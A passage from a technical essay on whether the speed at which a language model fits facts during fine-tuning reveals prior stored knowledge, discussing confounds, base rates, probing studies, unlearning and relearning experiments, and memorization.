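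Learning the answer format also inflates k. If learning the format quickly makes every bare answer five times as likely, fact A rises from 0.001 to 0.005 before the model has learned anything about it, and the rest of the rise gives a k of 0.157 instead of 0.198. For C, the format could account for the whole rise. Teaching the format first avoids this. In one of their methods for preventing forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues do this by training for an epoch on known facts alone. A speed test could do the same with facts that it then leaves out of the test, and measure z₀ at the end of that epoch.

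Late steps in a run may also change the model less than early ones. If the learning rate falls to zero along a single cosine curve, the first half of the run accounts for 82% of the total learning rate, so a fact that the model fits late will seem to have a low k. Dividing by the sum of the learning rates up to step t, rather than by t, roughly corrects for this. But when Zucchet and colleagues kept switching their model to new groups of people, it learned new individuals more easily as training went on. Values of k are therefore safest to compare over the same stretch of the same run.

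### Whether speed adds anything to sampling

The speed test earns its cost only if k carries information about prior knowledge that the starting probability lacks.

Suppose a model initially gives the correct answers to facts A and B the same probability, so sampling can't distinguish them, but it learns A four times as fast. Pretraining may have stored something about A that doesn't yet show in the model's answers. The model might also learn A faster because its answer is a common word, or because other training examples happen to push the model toward it.

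The four experiments that compared known with new facts don't settle this, because they give times and accuracies, not rates corrected for the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues' data would be hard to reanalyze this way because, without the two middle categories, there are few or no pairs of a known and an unknown fact that start at the same probability. The problem is milder for Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's latent facts, but an answer that appears among 50 samples will usually have started at a higher probability than one that doesn't.

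A proper test needs a way to determine what the model knows without using sampling or fitting speed. Dang and colleagues' experiment with invented people provides one, because the experimenters decided which facts the model had read. With such data, one could try to predict whether the model had read a fact, first from z₀ alone and then from z₀ and k together. If adding k doesn't improve the predictions on fresh examples, there is no reason to measure it. Some facts should appear only a few times in the earlier training, so that their starting probabilities stay as low as those of facts the model never read.

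Recording the number of exposures instead of a plain yes or no would also be sensible. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) pretrained a small model on invented facts of widely varying frequency. The model stored the rare facts more weakly, even when it could recall all of the facts in the pretraining format, and the researchers conclude that knowing a fact is a matter of degree. Labeling one example "known" therefore means applying a threshold to a continuous scale.

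*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) models the probability of a correct answer as a smooth function of how often a fact appeared in the training data, which removes the need to determine when the model learned any particular fact. However, I see no way to judge a single weak label from such a curve, except by using the average for its group.

### Answers that are easy to learn

A model fits some answers quickly regardless of what it already knew about the subject. Country names recur throughout a large training set, so the model is trained to produce each one repeatedly, whereas the name of someone's spouse usually appears only once.

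Frequent answers are the most serious case. Ghosal and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a model responds to the type of question and ignores the subject, for example by answering "actor" whenever it is asked about an occupation. They prove that, in a one-layer transformer, training on weakly stored facts shifts attention away from the subject and so encourages this shortcut. An example whose correct answer is "actor" will then count as fitted early.

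An experimenter can check whether a gain is specific to the training example by measuring the same answer's probability on other questions. Suppose the probability of "actor" rises from 0.02 to 0.30 on a training question about one person, and from 0.02 to 0.25 on questions about people who aren't actors and aren't in the training set. The log-odds rise by 3.0 and 2.8, so over 90% of the apparent progress is unrelated to the person in the question.

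A long answer can take a long time to fit even when the model already knows most of it. *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) describes a tokenizer that splits the seven digits of a medical code into pieces such as 123, 456 and 7. The model has to get every piece right, so the slowest piece sets the fitting time. The log-odds equation covers only one token, so k has to be estimated separately for each piece, given the correct pieces before it.

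An example's fitting time should also depend on similar items in the training data. Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured how close their invented place names were to real cities in the model's internal representations. The average cosine similarity was 0.45 for random identifiers and 0.71 for realistic names. This overlap predicted how much the model forgot. It should also speed up fitting when an example's neighbors share its answer and slow it down when they have other answers.

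Popularity is harder to separate from knowledge. The journal version of the Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi preprint reports a hazard ratio of 1.68 for annotation counts, down from 2.42, and 2.60 for latent knowledge, down only slightly from 2.72. But the hazard ratio between terms one standard deviation above the average annotation count and terms one standard deviation below it is 1.68², or about 2.8. Over that range, popularity predicts speed about as well as latent knowledge does.

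The journal version also compares both predictors on the same scale, measuring latent knowledge by the share of correct samples. The odds ratios per standard deviation are 4.31 for latent knowledge and 2.07 for annotations. Latent knowledge is probably the stronger predictor, but its 95% interval runs from 1.96 to 9.52, so the two could be about equal. A fast fit may therefore mean only that the term is popular.

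### Comparing like with like

Balancing the relations, as Gekhman and colleagues did, deals with only one of these influences. A matched comparison goes further:

1. Pair each Unknown example with a Known one from the same relation, with an answer of the same length in tokens.
2. Within those limits, choose pairs whose answers are about equally frequent in the training set and whose subjects are about equally popular.
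3. Train on all the pairs in one run, and record which example of each pair the model fits first. This works even if it never fits the other one.
4. Repeat the pairing with the starting probability as an additional matching condition.

Suppose the model fits the Known example first in 170 of 200 pairs, but in only 110 of 200 once the starting probabilities match. The second figure is 55%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 62%, so the Known examples' higher starting probabilities explain most of the gap and perhaps all of it. Even without matching, the model fits the Unknown example first in 30 pairs, and no one could identify those pairs from the fitting times alone.

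Matching discards examples that have no partner. A regression can use them all:

log-odds of being fitted in interval j = α_j + β₁ × known + β₂ × z₀ + β₃ × length + β₄ × answer frequency + β₅ × similarity + β₆ × popularity

Each example contributes one row for every interval in which it is still unfitted, and α_j lets the overall pace change during the run. The model can also include relation as another set of categories. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used this kind of model, with their own predictors, for the analysis that gave 4.31 and 2.07. Leaving out z₀ gives an estimate of the whole advantage of Known examples, and adding it shows how much of that advantage remains after accounting for their higher starting probabilities. That separation requires the two groups to overlap in starting probability, so the data must include WeaklyKnown and MaybeKnown facts.

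Checking whether the controls are good enough takes little compute. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, uses a classifier based only on the words of each text to measure how well the classes separate without the model. In a speed test, the equivalent classifier would predict Known or Unknown from the question and answer alone. It might do quite well just from whether a question is about a country. Fitting time is evidence about what the model stored only if it predicts the labels better than this classifier does.

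### Calibrating on the example itself

Membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a particular text was in the training data, faces the same problem of judging single examples. Its strongest methods estimate how a model would behave on that text if it had, or hadn't, trained on it, rather than applying one threshold to every text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models to test how well one can tell whether a model trained on a given text. For each text, they compared the target model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on it and of others that hadn't. With 128 reference models, a random training text scored above a random outside text less than 70% of the time under typical training conditions, compared with 50% for guessing.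 Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. They also note that subtle differences between training runs can flip the verdict on a few texts, which matters most when the test allows very few false alarms.

Most people who would run a speed test cannot pretrain many models with one fact left out. They can instead give each example a twin with the same relation and answer but an invented subject. Over ten runs, say, each example could appear in its real form in five and as its twin in the other five. If the real version takes 30 to 45 steps to fit and the twin takes 35 to 60, the answer itself is easy to fit and the subject hardly matters. If the twin takes 150 to 200 steps, the speed depends on something the model associates with the real name.

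A model may fit an example faster because the name is familiar, even if the fact is new to it. The twins would therefore need testing on facts that the experimenter can make known or unknown to the model. Repeating the runs averages out random variation between seeds, but it doesn't remove the effect of item difficulty, because an easy answer is easy in every run.

### How common known examples are

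If Known examples are rare, even a good test can be wrong about most of the examples it labels Known. At epoch 20, the model tested by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had learned 60 of 61 facts with latent knowledge and 515 of 739 without, the only whole-number counts for the 800 medical codes that match the reported percentages. A test that labeled every fact learned by then as Known would be wrong about 515 of 575.

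Using "fitted by epoch 20" as a test for latent knowledge would have caught 60 of the 61 facts with latent knowledge, but it would also have flagged 515 others. Only 10% of the flagged facts had latent knowledge, compared with the 7.6% expected from picking facts at random.

An earlier cutoff should do better, but not necessarily by much. Learning peaked at epoch 2 for facts the model had latent knowledge of and at epoch 4 for the others, so the two peak velocities can't be compared directly. At epoch 4, however, the model was learning roughly 72 facts without latent knowledge and at most 13 with it, since 13 was that group's peak. So at least about 85% of the facts it was learning then were unknown according to the sampling test.

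The conclusion is less certain for epoch 2. The model was learning about 13 latent facts then, which would be a majority only if it was learning fewer than 13 of the other 739. That would be a rate below 1.8%, less than a fifth of the rate those 739 reached two epochs later. Such a steep rise is unlikely because the velocities come from smoothed curves, but the peaks alone don't rule it out.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

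odds that a fast example is Known = odds before the test × (share of Known examples that are fast / share of Unknown examples that are fast)

Before the test, the odds that a medical code was latent were 61 to 739, or about 1 to 12. Fast fitting would have to be 12 times as common among latent facts as among the rest for a quickly fitted fact to have an even chance of being latent, and 109 times as common for that chance to reach 90%. Dang and colleagues report that over 95% of known facts and about half of new ones were fitted after three epochs, a ratio of only about 1.9. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, about a third of the facts fitted by then would be new.

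The reverse inference, from slow fitting to a lack of latent knowledge, is more reliable. The model had latent knowledge of only one of the 225 codes it hadn't learned by epoch 20. This is partly due to the base rate, since the model had no latent knowledge of 92% of all the codes.

### Reporting error rates at a threshold

A speed test should be reported with both of its error rates at a stated cutoff. Suppose an experimenter uses one set of labelled examples to choose a cutoff of step 40, then applies it to a fresh set, classifying an example as Known if the model fits it by that step. The model fits 600 of 1,000 Known examples in time and 50 of 1,000 Unknown ones. The test therefore misses 40% of the Known examples and misclassifies 5% of the Unknown ones, and a Known example is 12 times as likely as an Unknown one to be fitted by the cutoff. The probability that a quickly fitted example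 is Known also depends on the proportion of Known examples in the data being tested.

| Share of Known examples in the dataset | Share of fast examples that are Known |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 7.6% (as for the medical codes) | 50% |
| 50% | 92% |

Anyone who applies the test to a new dataset has to estimate the first column, for instance by sampling the model on a random subset. The error rates apply to the new dataset only if the model, the training settings and the kinds of question stay the same.

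The rates also need uncertainty intervals. With 50 false alarms in 1,000, the true rate could be between 3.8% and 6.5%, and the ratio between about 9 and 16. A stricter threshold needs more data, since the true rate may be 1% even when a test finds no false alarms among 300 Unknown examples. For more complicated scores, *OLMo-Detect* uses the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the test examples. The bootstrap measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of examples but not the variation between training runs, so the training has to be repeated as well.

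An error rate can't be more accurate than the labels it is based on. The labels for the medical codes may contain more errors than the 3% that Gekhman and colleagues estimate for theirs. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi checked their 50-sample probe by drawing 500 samples for each of ten terms. Fifty samples had not been enough for one of the terms, "Tapered finger". Ten terms are too few for a reliable rate, but if one in ten of the 739 facts labelled as lacking latent knowledge were mislabelled, the probe would have missed about 74 latent facts, more than the 61 it found.

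## Stored knowledge that sampling misses

More samples would have corrected the label for "Tapered finger", because the model sometimes gives that code. Other stored facts are too improbable to turn up in any practical number of samples, but fitting speed might reveal them. Suppose an answer has a starting probability of 0.0001. A thousand samples will miss it about nine times in ten, and the log-odds equation gives a fitting time of 10.2/k. But if pretraining had stored the fact in a way that quadrupled k, the model would fit it as early as an ordinary fact with a starting probability of 0.15.

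Fitting speed can reveal knowledge that sampling misses only if models store facts they almost never state and this storage speeds up fitting. Studies of factual recall give good evidence of such storage. The evidence on speed comes mainly from unlearning studies, where experimenters know that the model once stored the content.

### Facts that never come up in 1,000 samples

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the answers a model generates with what its internal activations reveal. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. They measured knowledge with K, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

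External scores, such as the answer's probability or P(True), use only the model's output probabilities. The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states to separate right from wrong answers to other questions. K was higher with the probe than with any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On the Volvo B58 question, where P(True) gave a right and a wrong answer the same score, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.47 and the best wrong answer 0.07.

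On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never generated it. Counting only cases where the reference answer also had a probability below 1% reduces the share to about one in eight (7.2% of all questions).

Some of these could be luck, since a probe that scored at random would rank the reference answer above ten distinct wrong candidates on one question in eleven. But a preference for likely answers can't explain the result. The correct answers in the probe's training data were ones the model gave under greedy decoding, so a probe that had only learned to favor likely answers would have ranked the never-sampled ones near the bottom.

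If the same proportions held for SliCK's Unknown group, roughly one fact in eight would be stored in this sense, several times the 3% that Gekhman and colleagues' earlier fine-tuning test suggested. Both figures can be right because the probe also counts facts that the model can only recognize.

### Recall that depends on how one asks

A fact can also look Unknown because the question is a poor cue for it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, drawing eight answers to each question. They call a fact encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the preceding article text. They call it known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it, two direct and two reverse. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where the band first played,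 and a reverse question asks which band first played there.

The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they had to answer immediately. Recall failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. But it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

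These percentages aren't error rates for the label Unknown, because a fact that the model gets right in three answers out of eight fails this test of knowing, but SliCK would label it Known. The effect of model size does carry over. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A fact that sampling misses may well be absent from the small models used for fitting experiments, but in a much larger model, a missed Wikipedia fact is more likely to be stored but hard to recall. When labelling facts for such a model, it helps to ask about each fact in both directions and to try the source passage as a prompt, though the passage also makes guessing easier.

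Letting the model reason before answering recovers some of these facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. With up to 100 samples per question, reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, so they required little deduction.

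Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation. When the experimenters replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on the other, up from 45.7%. Related facts that the model recalled while reasoning also helped. Giving it a short list of these facts, without any that revealed the answer, produced most of the gain even with reasoning off.

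SliCK prompts the model to answer immediately, so its Unknown group can include facts that the same model would state after a few sentences of reasoning. But labels based on answers reached by reasoning can also be wrong, because a model can sometimes work out an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore turn reasoning off when they test whether a model has encoded a fact. They found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but not recalled, and also 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded.

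Training on other questions can bring out missed facts too. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for generating correct answers, and removed every test question that shared a fact with the training set. After training, the models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the test questions for which none of 128 earlier samples had been right. The original models could usually produce the recovered answers within 256 samples, so most of these facts were probably rare in their output rather than unreachable. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did much less. On a set of real search queries, it left Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at about 30%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46%.

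### Comparing with a model that never had the content

None of these studies trained a model on its own hidden facts and measured how quickly it fit them. Unlearning experiments come closer. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular content from a model, and relearning is fine-tuning that brings the content back.

Relearning time means little by itself because, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, it lacks a reliable baseline. If performance returns after 40 steps, the content may have been hidden, or it may take 40 steps to learn from scratch. A comparison model with the same architecture and the same training data except for that content can settle this. If both models start at the same performance and the unlearned model improves faster under the same relearning, its parameters must still hold something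 useful that its outputs did not show.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for language and arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. For language, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a comparison model on the English alone. For arithmetic, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four operations, and a comparison model on addition and subtraction only, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

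They then trained the model that had seen everything to copy the comparison model's output probabilities, including its poor predictions on Korean or on multiplication and division. They did the same with a randomly initialized model, and by the end all three models behaved almost identically. Finally, they trained each one on the missing content for 500 steps, at ten learning rates.

The model that had once learned the content relearned it much faster than the comparison model at every learning rate. The randomly initialized copy learned at about the same speed as the comparison model. This copy had seen the same Korean text and arithmetic problems during the copying stage, so that exposure can't explain the faster relearning.

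This is the best evidence that speed can provide information that the starting probabilities lack. In the log-odds equation, the models had nearly the same z₀ but different values of k. A second result supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues shrank an unlearned model's weights by varying amounts, added random noise, and retrained the model to restore its other abilities. The more they damaged the original weights, the more slowly the model relearned the unlearned material.

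The fast model went through both pretraining and the copying stage, so some of its lead could come from having trained for longer in total than either of the others. More importantly, Korean and multiplication are broad skills, in which every training example helps with the rest. Other examples don't help with an isolated fact, so the effect there could be much smaller.

A fair comparison also has to account for the models' starting scores and the relearning data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) subtracts the starting score from every relearning curve and finds that the model retrained without the content is the slowest to pick it up. But this doesn't make the models equal, since a gain from 10% may be easier or harder than the same gain from 40%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead compares saved versions of two unlearned models that have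 nearly the same accuracy before relearning, and still finds a difference afterward. The relearning data matter because models recover with fewer examples when they train on the forgotten data than on retained or unrelated data, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret than fast relearning. *UNO* (2025) applied a relearning test to image generators that had unlearned one class of image. After 50 updates, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than a model retrained without it when the images were handwritten digits, and more when they were celebrity faces. Slow relearning therefore doesn't show that the content is gone, because an unlearned model can be slower than one that never had the content. Presumably, unlearning left its parameters in a state that makes the content hard to learn.

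### Testing facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger avoid the missing baseline by not timing anything. They split the unlearned facts at random into a training part T and a test part V, retrain the model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out V from T. Any knowledge of V that appears must then have been in the model already. Their measure is

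recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

One of their datasets has questions about the years of major twentieth-century events, with 628 in T and 157 in V. They applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B using the facts written as plain text, then retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried.

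The recovery rate needs a correction for guessing. Suppose the unlearned model scores 60% on V after retraining and the original scores 66%, for a recovery rate of 91%. With four options, random guessing would score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 38%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 35/41, or 85%, which is a better estimate of how much knowledge came back.

The correction matters most for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before applying the same unlearning methods. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. If the original model scored near 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means the unlearned model did little better than one that never had the facts. Facts taught by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts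 from pretraining, so results from one kind may not carry over to the other.

A low recovery rate still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. In one test, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of the network's layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide the birthdays. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other hidden birthdays brought it back to 83%, so the method can recover facts that are known to be there. But Deeb and Roger expect the method to fail if each fact is hidden in a different place. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a case in which relearning part of the forgotten material recovered little else, which could mean that the rest was removed or that it was better hidden.

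### Whether sentence form explains the recovery

Training on some facts may bring back others because they share a topic. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that models recovered more when the retraining text was closer in topic to the forgotten content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues object that the larger text sets also got more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about the character.

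The paper argues that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. Its experiment used a model that had learned the details of 200 invented authors and then unlearned 10 of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, and another asked for the full names of different authors. Retraining on the second set brought back far more of the forgotten names, under all three unlearning methods.

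Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is") and had affected the names less. Retraining on the same wording restored it, and the model then produced the names again. When Yoon and colleagues had the model unlearn varied paraphrases of the questions instead, the names were much harder to recover.

This is a serious problem for anyone who measures relearning by the average loss on whole answers. The loss can drop quickly because the model is recovering a stock phrase, whether or not it still has the fact. The controls for answer format also work here. Researchers can score only the tokens that carry the fact, such as the name, and restore the wording with questions about other subjects before the timing starts.

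However, sentence form can't explain where the names came from. Yoon and colleagues also ran both retraining sets on a model that had never trained on the ten authors, and it produced none of their names as answers at any measurement through 47 steps, so the retraining data didn't supply them. The same reasoning applies to Deeb and Roger's result. The shared format of their T and V questions may trigger the recovery, but the recovered facts still had to come from the model's weights.

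### When nobody knows the fact's history

Nobody knows whether pretraining stored an ordinary Unknown fact, and retraining a large model without that one fact for comparison is impractical. The nearest substitute is the invented twin from the previous section, but it doesn't control for everything else the model associates with the real name.

Such associations can speed up learning even if the model never stored the fact itself. A model trained on Japanese would probably learn Korean faster than one trained only on English, without having stored any Korean. Likewise, a model trained on a lot of text about a scientist may quickly learn where she was born because it already links her to the region. Lee and colleagues controlled each model's training data, so their comparison model isolates the content.

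Leaving the fact out of training is a stronger test. If the model is trained only on other, independent facts and then starts to produce this one more often than guessing would allow, it must have stored the fact before training. Failure to produce the fact is much weaker evidence that it was not stored. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 87 to 94% of the questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples stayed wrong after training, but the model may well have stored some of those facts.

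To test speed directly, an experimenter could take the *Inside-Out* questions that sampling missed completely and divide them by whether the probe ranks the reference answer first. The experimenter would then match the two groups on starting probability, answer length and popularity, and fine-tune on both. A higher k in the group where the probe ranks the reference answer first would show that speed can detect hidden facts. Without such a result, an unexpectedly fast fit is a good reason to retest the fact on the original model with a probe, its source passage or reasoning, but not enough to relabel it Known.

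## When memorization hides the gap

Fitting speed can reveal stored knowledge only while a model fits known and new examples at different rates. With enough training it fits them all, as Gekhman and colleagues' model had done by epoch 50. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the model was about 1.9 times as likely to have fitted a known fact as a new one after three epochs, but at most 1.05 times as likely after 20. By then, you can tell almost nothing from a fitted fact about whether the model knew it before fine-tuning.

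In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can fit randomly labelled data. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) points out that networks can do this only by memorizing all of the data. Also in 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn regular patterns before they memorize noise, so the early part of a training curve is the informative part.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models that had memorized wrong labels did so by building on the components that compute right answers. A student model that reproduces its supervisor's mistake may therefore still compute the right answer along the way.

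### What makes new content fit fast

The gap can also be small from the start. Even a well-known fact takes at least one exposure to fit, unless the model already gives the answer. If new facts take only one or two exposures, the difference must be small.

Larger models memorize faster. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized when it was the model's top prediction, which is the same criterion as "fitted" for a one-token answer. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the text, even at the same optimizer learning rate. They also memorized more before they began to overfit, so overfitting alone doesn't explain their speed.

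*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that memorization also speeds up during training. It ranked training sequences from most to least common and counted how many presentations a model needed to memorize each. Rarer sequences, which tend to appear later, needed fewer. A tenfold increase in rank cut the number about sevenfold in one-layer models and fivefold in twelve-layer ones. The largest one-layer models eventually memorized new sequences after a single presentation. If a pretrained language model could do the same with facts, fitting speed would no longer distinguish known examples from unknown ones.

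There is less evidence on model size from fine-tuning. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, taught Qwen2.5 models 126 facts about events of 2024 and then tested them with reworded questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 38% of the questions correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model answered 72%. However, the researchers measured retention after training, not speed, so the size of the gap in very large models remains unknown.

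A higher optimizer learning rate also makes new content fit faster. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared five rates. At 0.000002, the model was still below 70% accuracy on its training data after 10 epochs, and it memorized faster at 0.0002 than at 0.00005. But Tirumala and colleagues found that memorization slows again when the rate is too high.

A higher learning rate can hide the gap between Known and Unknown examples because exposures come in whole numbers. In the log-odds equation, raising the rate multiplies k by the same factor for both, so the ratio between their fitting times shouldn't change. Suppose, for example, that a Known example needs two exposures and an Unknown one needs eight. At four times the rate, the equation gives 0.5 and 2 exposures, but the Known example still takes one, so the fourfold gap becomes twofold. At eight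 times the rate, both take one exposure, so the gap disappears.

Runs at different rates can also differ in ways that don't show up in their training loss. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorize private details, compared runs at equal training loss. On one of its datasets, the runs with smaller rates had memorized less at every level of fit. Even after the loss had reached zero in every run, the smallest and largest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on a score based on the model's probabilities. Much of this difference came from greater confidence about everything in the training data. It fell to about 0.1 or less when *TRAP* compared each model with a reference model trained at the same rate.

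Repeating new facts within an epoch can make a model seem to learn them quickly. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) had a model memorize 100 invented facts about authors. It recalled 48% of them after three epochs and all of them after six. If every epoch had included five wordings of each fact, and each wording had helped as much as an exact repeat, the model would have recalled them all early in the second epoch. Counting exposures instead of epochs corrects for this repetition.

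Small datasets have a stronger effect. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) did many separate fine-tuning runs, each on only two new facts from a biomedical database. When they updated all the parameters, models of 1 to 3 billion parameters recalled both facts after 2.1 to 2.6 epochs on average, which is two or three exposures per fact. The facts with latent knowledge in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment took about 15 exposures. Applying a cutoff from that experiment here would label all of these new facts Known.

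With LoRA and the same optimizer learning rate, Dai and colleagues' models took 9.8 to 10.9 epochs. The training method alone therefore changed fitting times by a factor of about four or five, as much as the difference between known and new facts did.

A large dataset doesn't prevent memorization either. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places, and it learned all of them even when there were a million. Some had random identifiers for names, so pretraining can't have stored anything about them. The model also kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training set. Choosing among 200 countries takes at most 7.6 bits, so a million place-country pairs take at most 7.6 million bits, or about 0.005 bits for each of the model's 1.5 billion parameters.

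Random identifiers might even be easier to memorize than ordinary names. When Tirumala and colleagues put a unique number in front of each training passage, their smallest model memorized the passages faster. Part of the speedup came from enlarging the vocabulary to include the numbers, but using the numbers sped up memorization further.

### What makes known content fit slowly

The model may know a fact and still be slow to give it in the form the dataset requires. Suppose the dataset wants the capital of Toledo District in uppercase, and the pretrained model gives "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.27 but "PUNTA GORDA" only 0.001. By the log-odds equation, the uppercase form takes 7.91/k to fit, 4.9 times as long as the 1.62/k for the ordinary form. If every example uses uppercase, the model soon learns the format and the delay shrinks. The delay lasts longer when only a few examples use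 the unusual form, so a dataset with mixed formats needs a separate comparison for each format.

An unfamiliar question can have the same effect as an unfamiliar answer. Wu and colleagues taught their facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. After 20 epochs, the model reliably completed such strings, but it answered only 36% of ordinary questions about the same facts. Anyone who used ordinary questions to label the facts would have marked many of them Unknown, although the model had stored them all.

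Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi compared moderate with high latent knowledge and found that weak storage also slows fitting. For the most weakly stored facts, the difference from new facts is small. A stored fact that starts at 0.01 takes 5.59/k to fit, while a new fact that starts at 0.001 takes 7.91/k, only 1.4 times as long.

A model may also become less accurate on weakly stored facts while it trains on other examples. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown ones fell by about 13 percentage points. If a MaybeKnown fact were in the training set, training on it would help offset this loss, but the fact could still take longer to fit.

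### Testing whether a fitted fact carries over

Both kinds of content can fit fast or slowly, so the experimenter needs to test what the model can do with an example after fitting it. The table gives five tests for the fact that Benedict, Minnesota, is in Hubbard County.

| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Which county would a visitor to Benedict, Minnesota, be in? | Hubbard County |
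| Altered | Where is Benedict, Nebraska? | Not Hubbard County |
| Reversed | Which communities are in Hubbard County, Minnesota? | Benedict, among others |
| Two-step | What is the seat of the county that contains Benedict, Minnesota? | Park Rapids |
| Reasoning | Would someone from Benedict, Minnesota, have to leave the county to reach the courthouse in Park Rapids? | No |

Testing whether a model has stored a fact requires at least a reworded question. Jan and colleagues wrote test questions that shared no words with the training questions except essential names. Five models trained on questions and answers got 45 to 61% of them right, while models trained on the same facts as French-to-English translation exercises got only 12 to 22%. A translation model can produce the right English sentence without recalling the fact, because the French sentence already contains it. Fitting this kind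 of training example therefore doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact.

In a more extreme case, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025, *From Style to Facts*) trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024 until the loss stopped falling. The model then correctly answered 11% of questions about the articles.

Altering a question reveals when a model has tied the answer to the wording. *FineTuneBench* changed the dates in training questions about recent news to future ones, so the model should have declined to answer. Every model did poorly, including those that had answered reworded questions well.

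Results on the reversed question are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues point to the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't recall that B is A. Failure is therefore normal for newly learned facts and doesn't show that the model merely memorized the training question. A correct answer is more informative, because if the fine-tuning data contained the fact in one direction only, the model probably drew on something stored in pretraining. The original model should also be tested on the reversed question, since it may already be able to answer it.

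Models struggle with two-step questions even when they recall each fact almost perfectly. After Dai and colleagues taught models 1,000 new facts, recall was 97% or higher, but the models answered only 5 to 18% of questions that required chaining two of the facts. Accuracy on these questions stayed between 8 and 18% for models from 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 100 or more facts, and rose to between 30 and 61% when each run used just two facts. In the runs that succeeded, the model did not reliably answer the two-step question until two to six epochs after it had memorized the facts.

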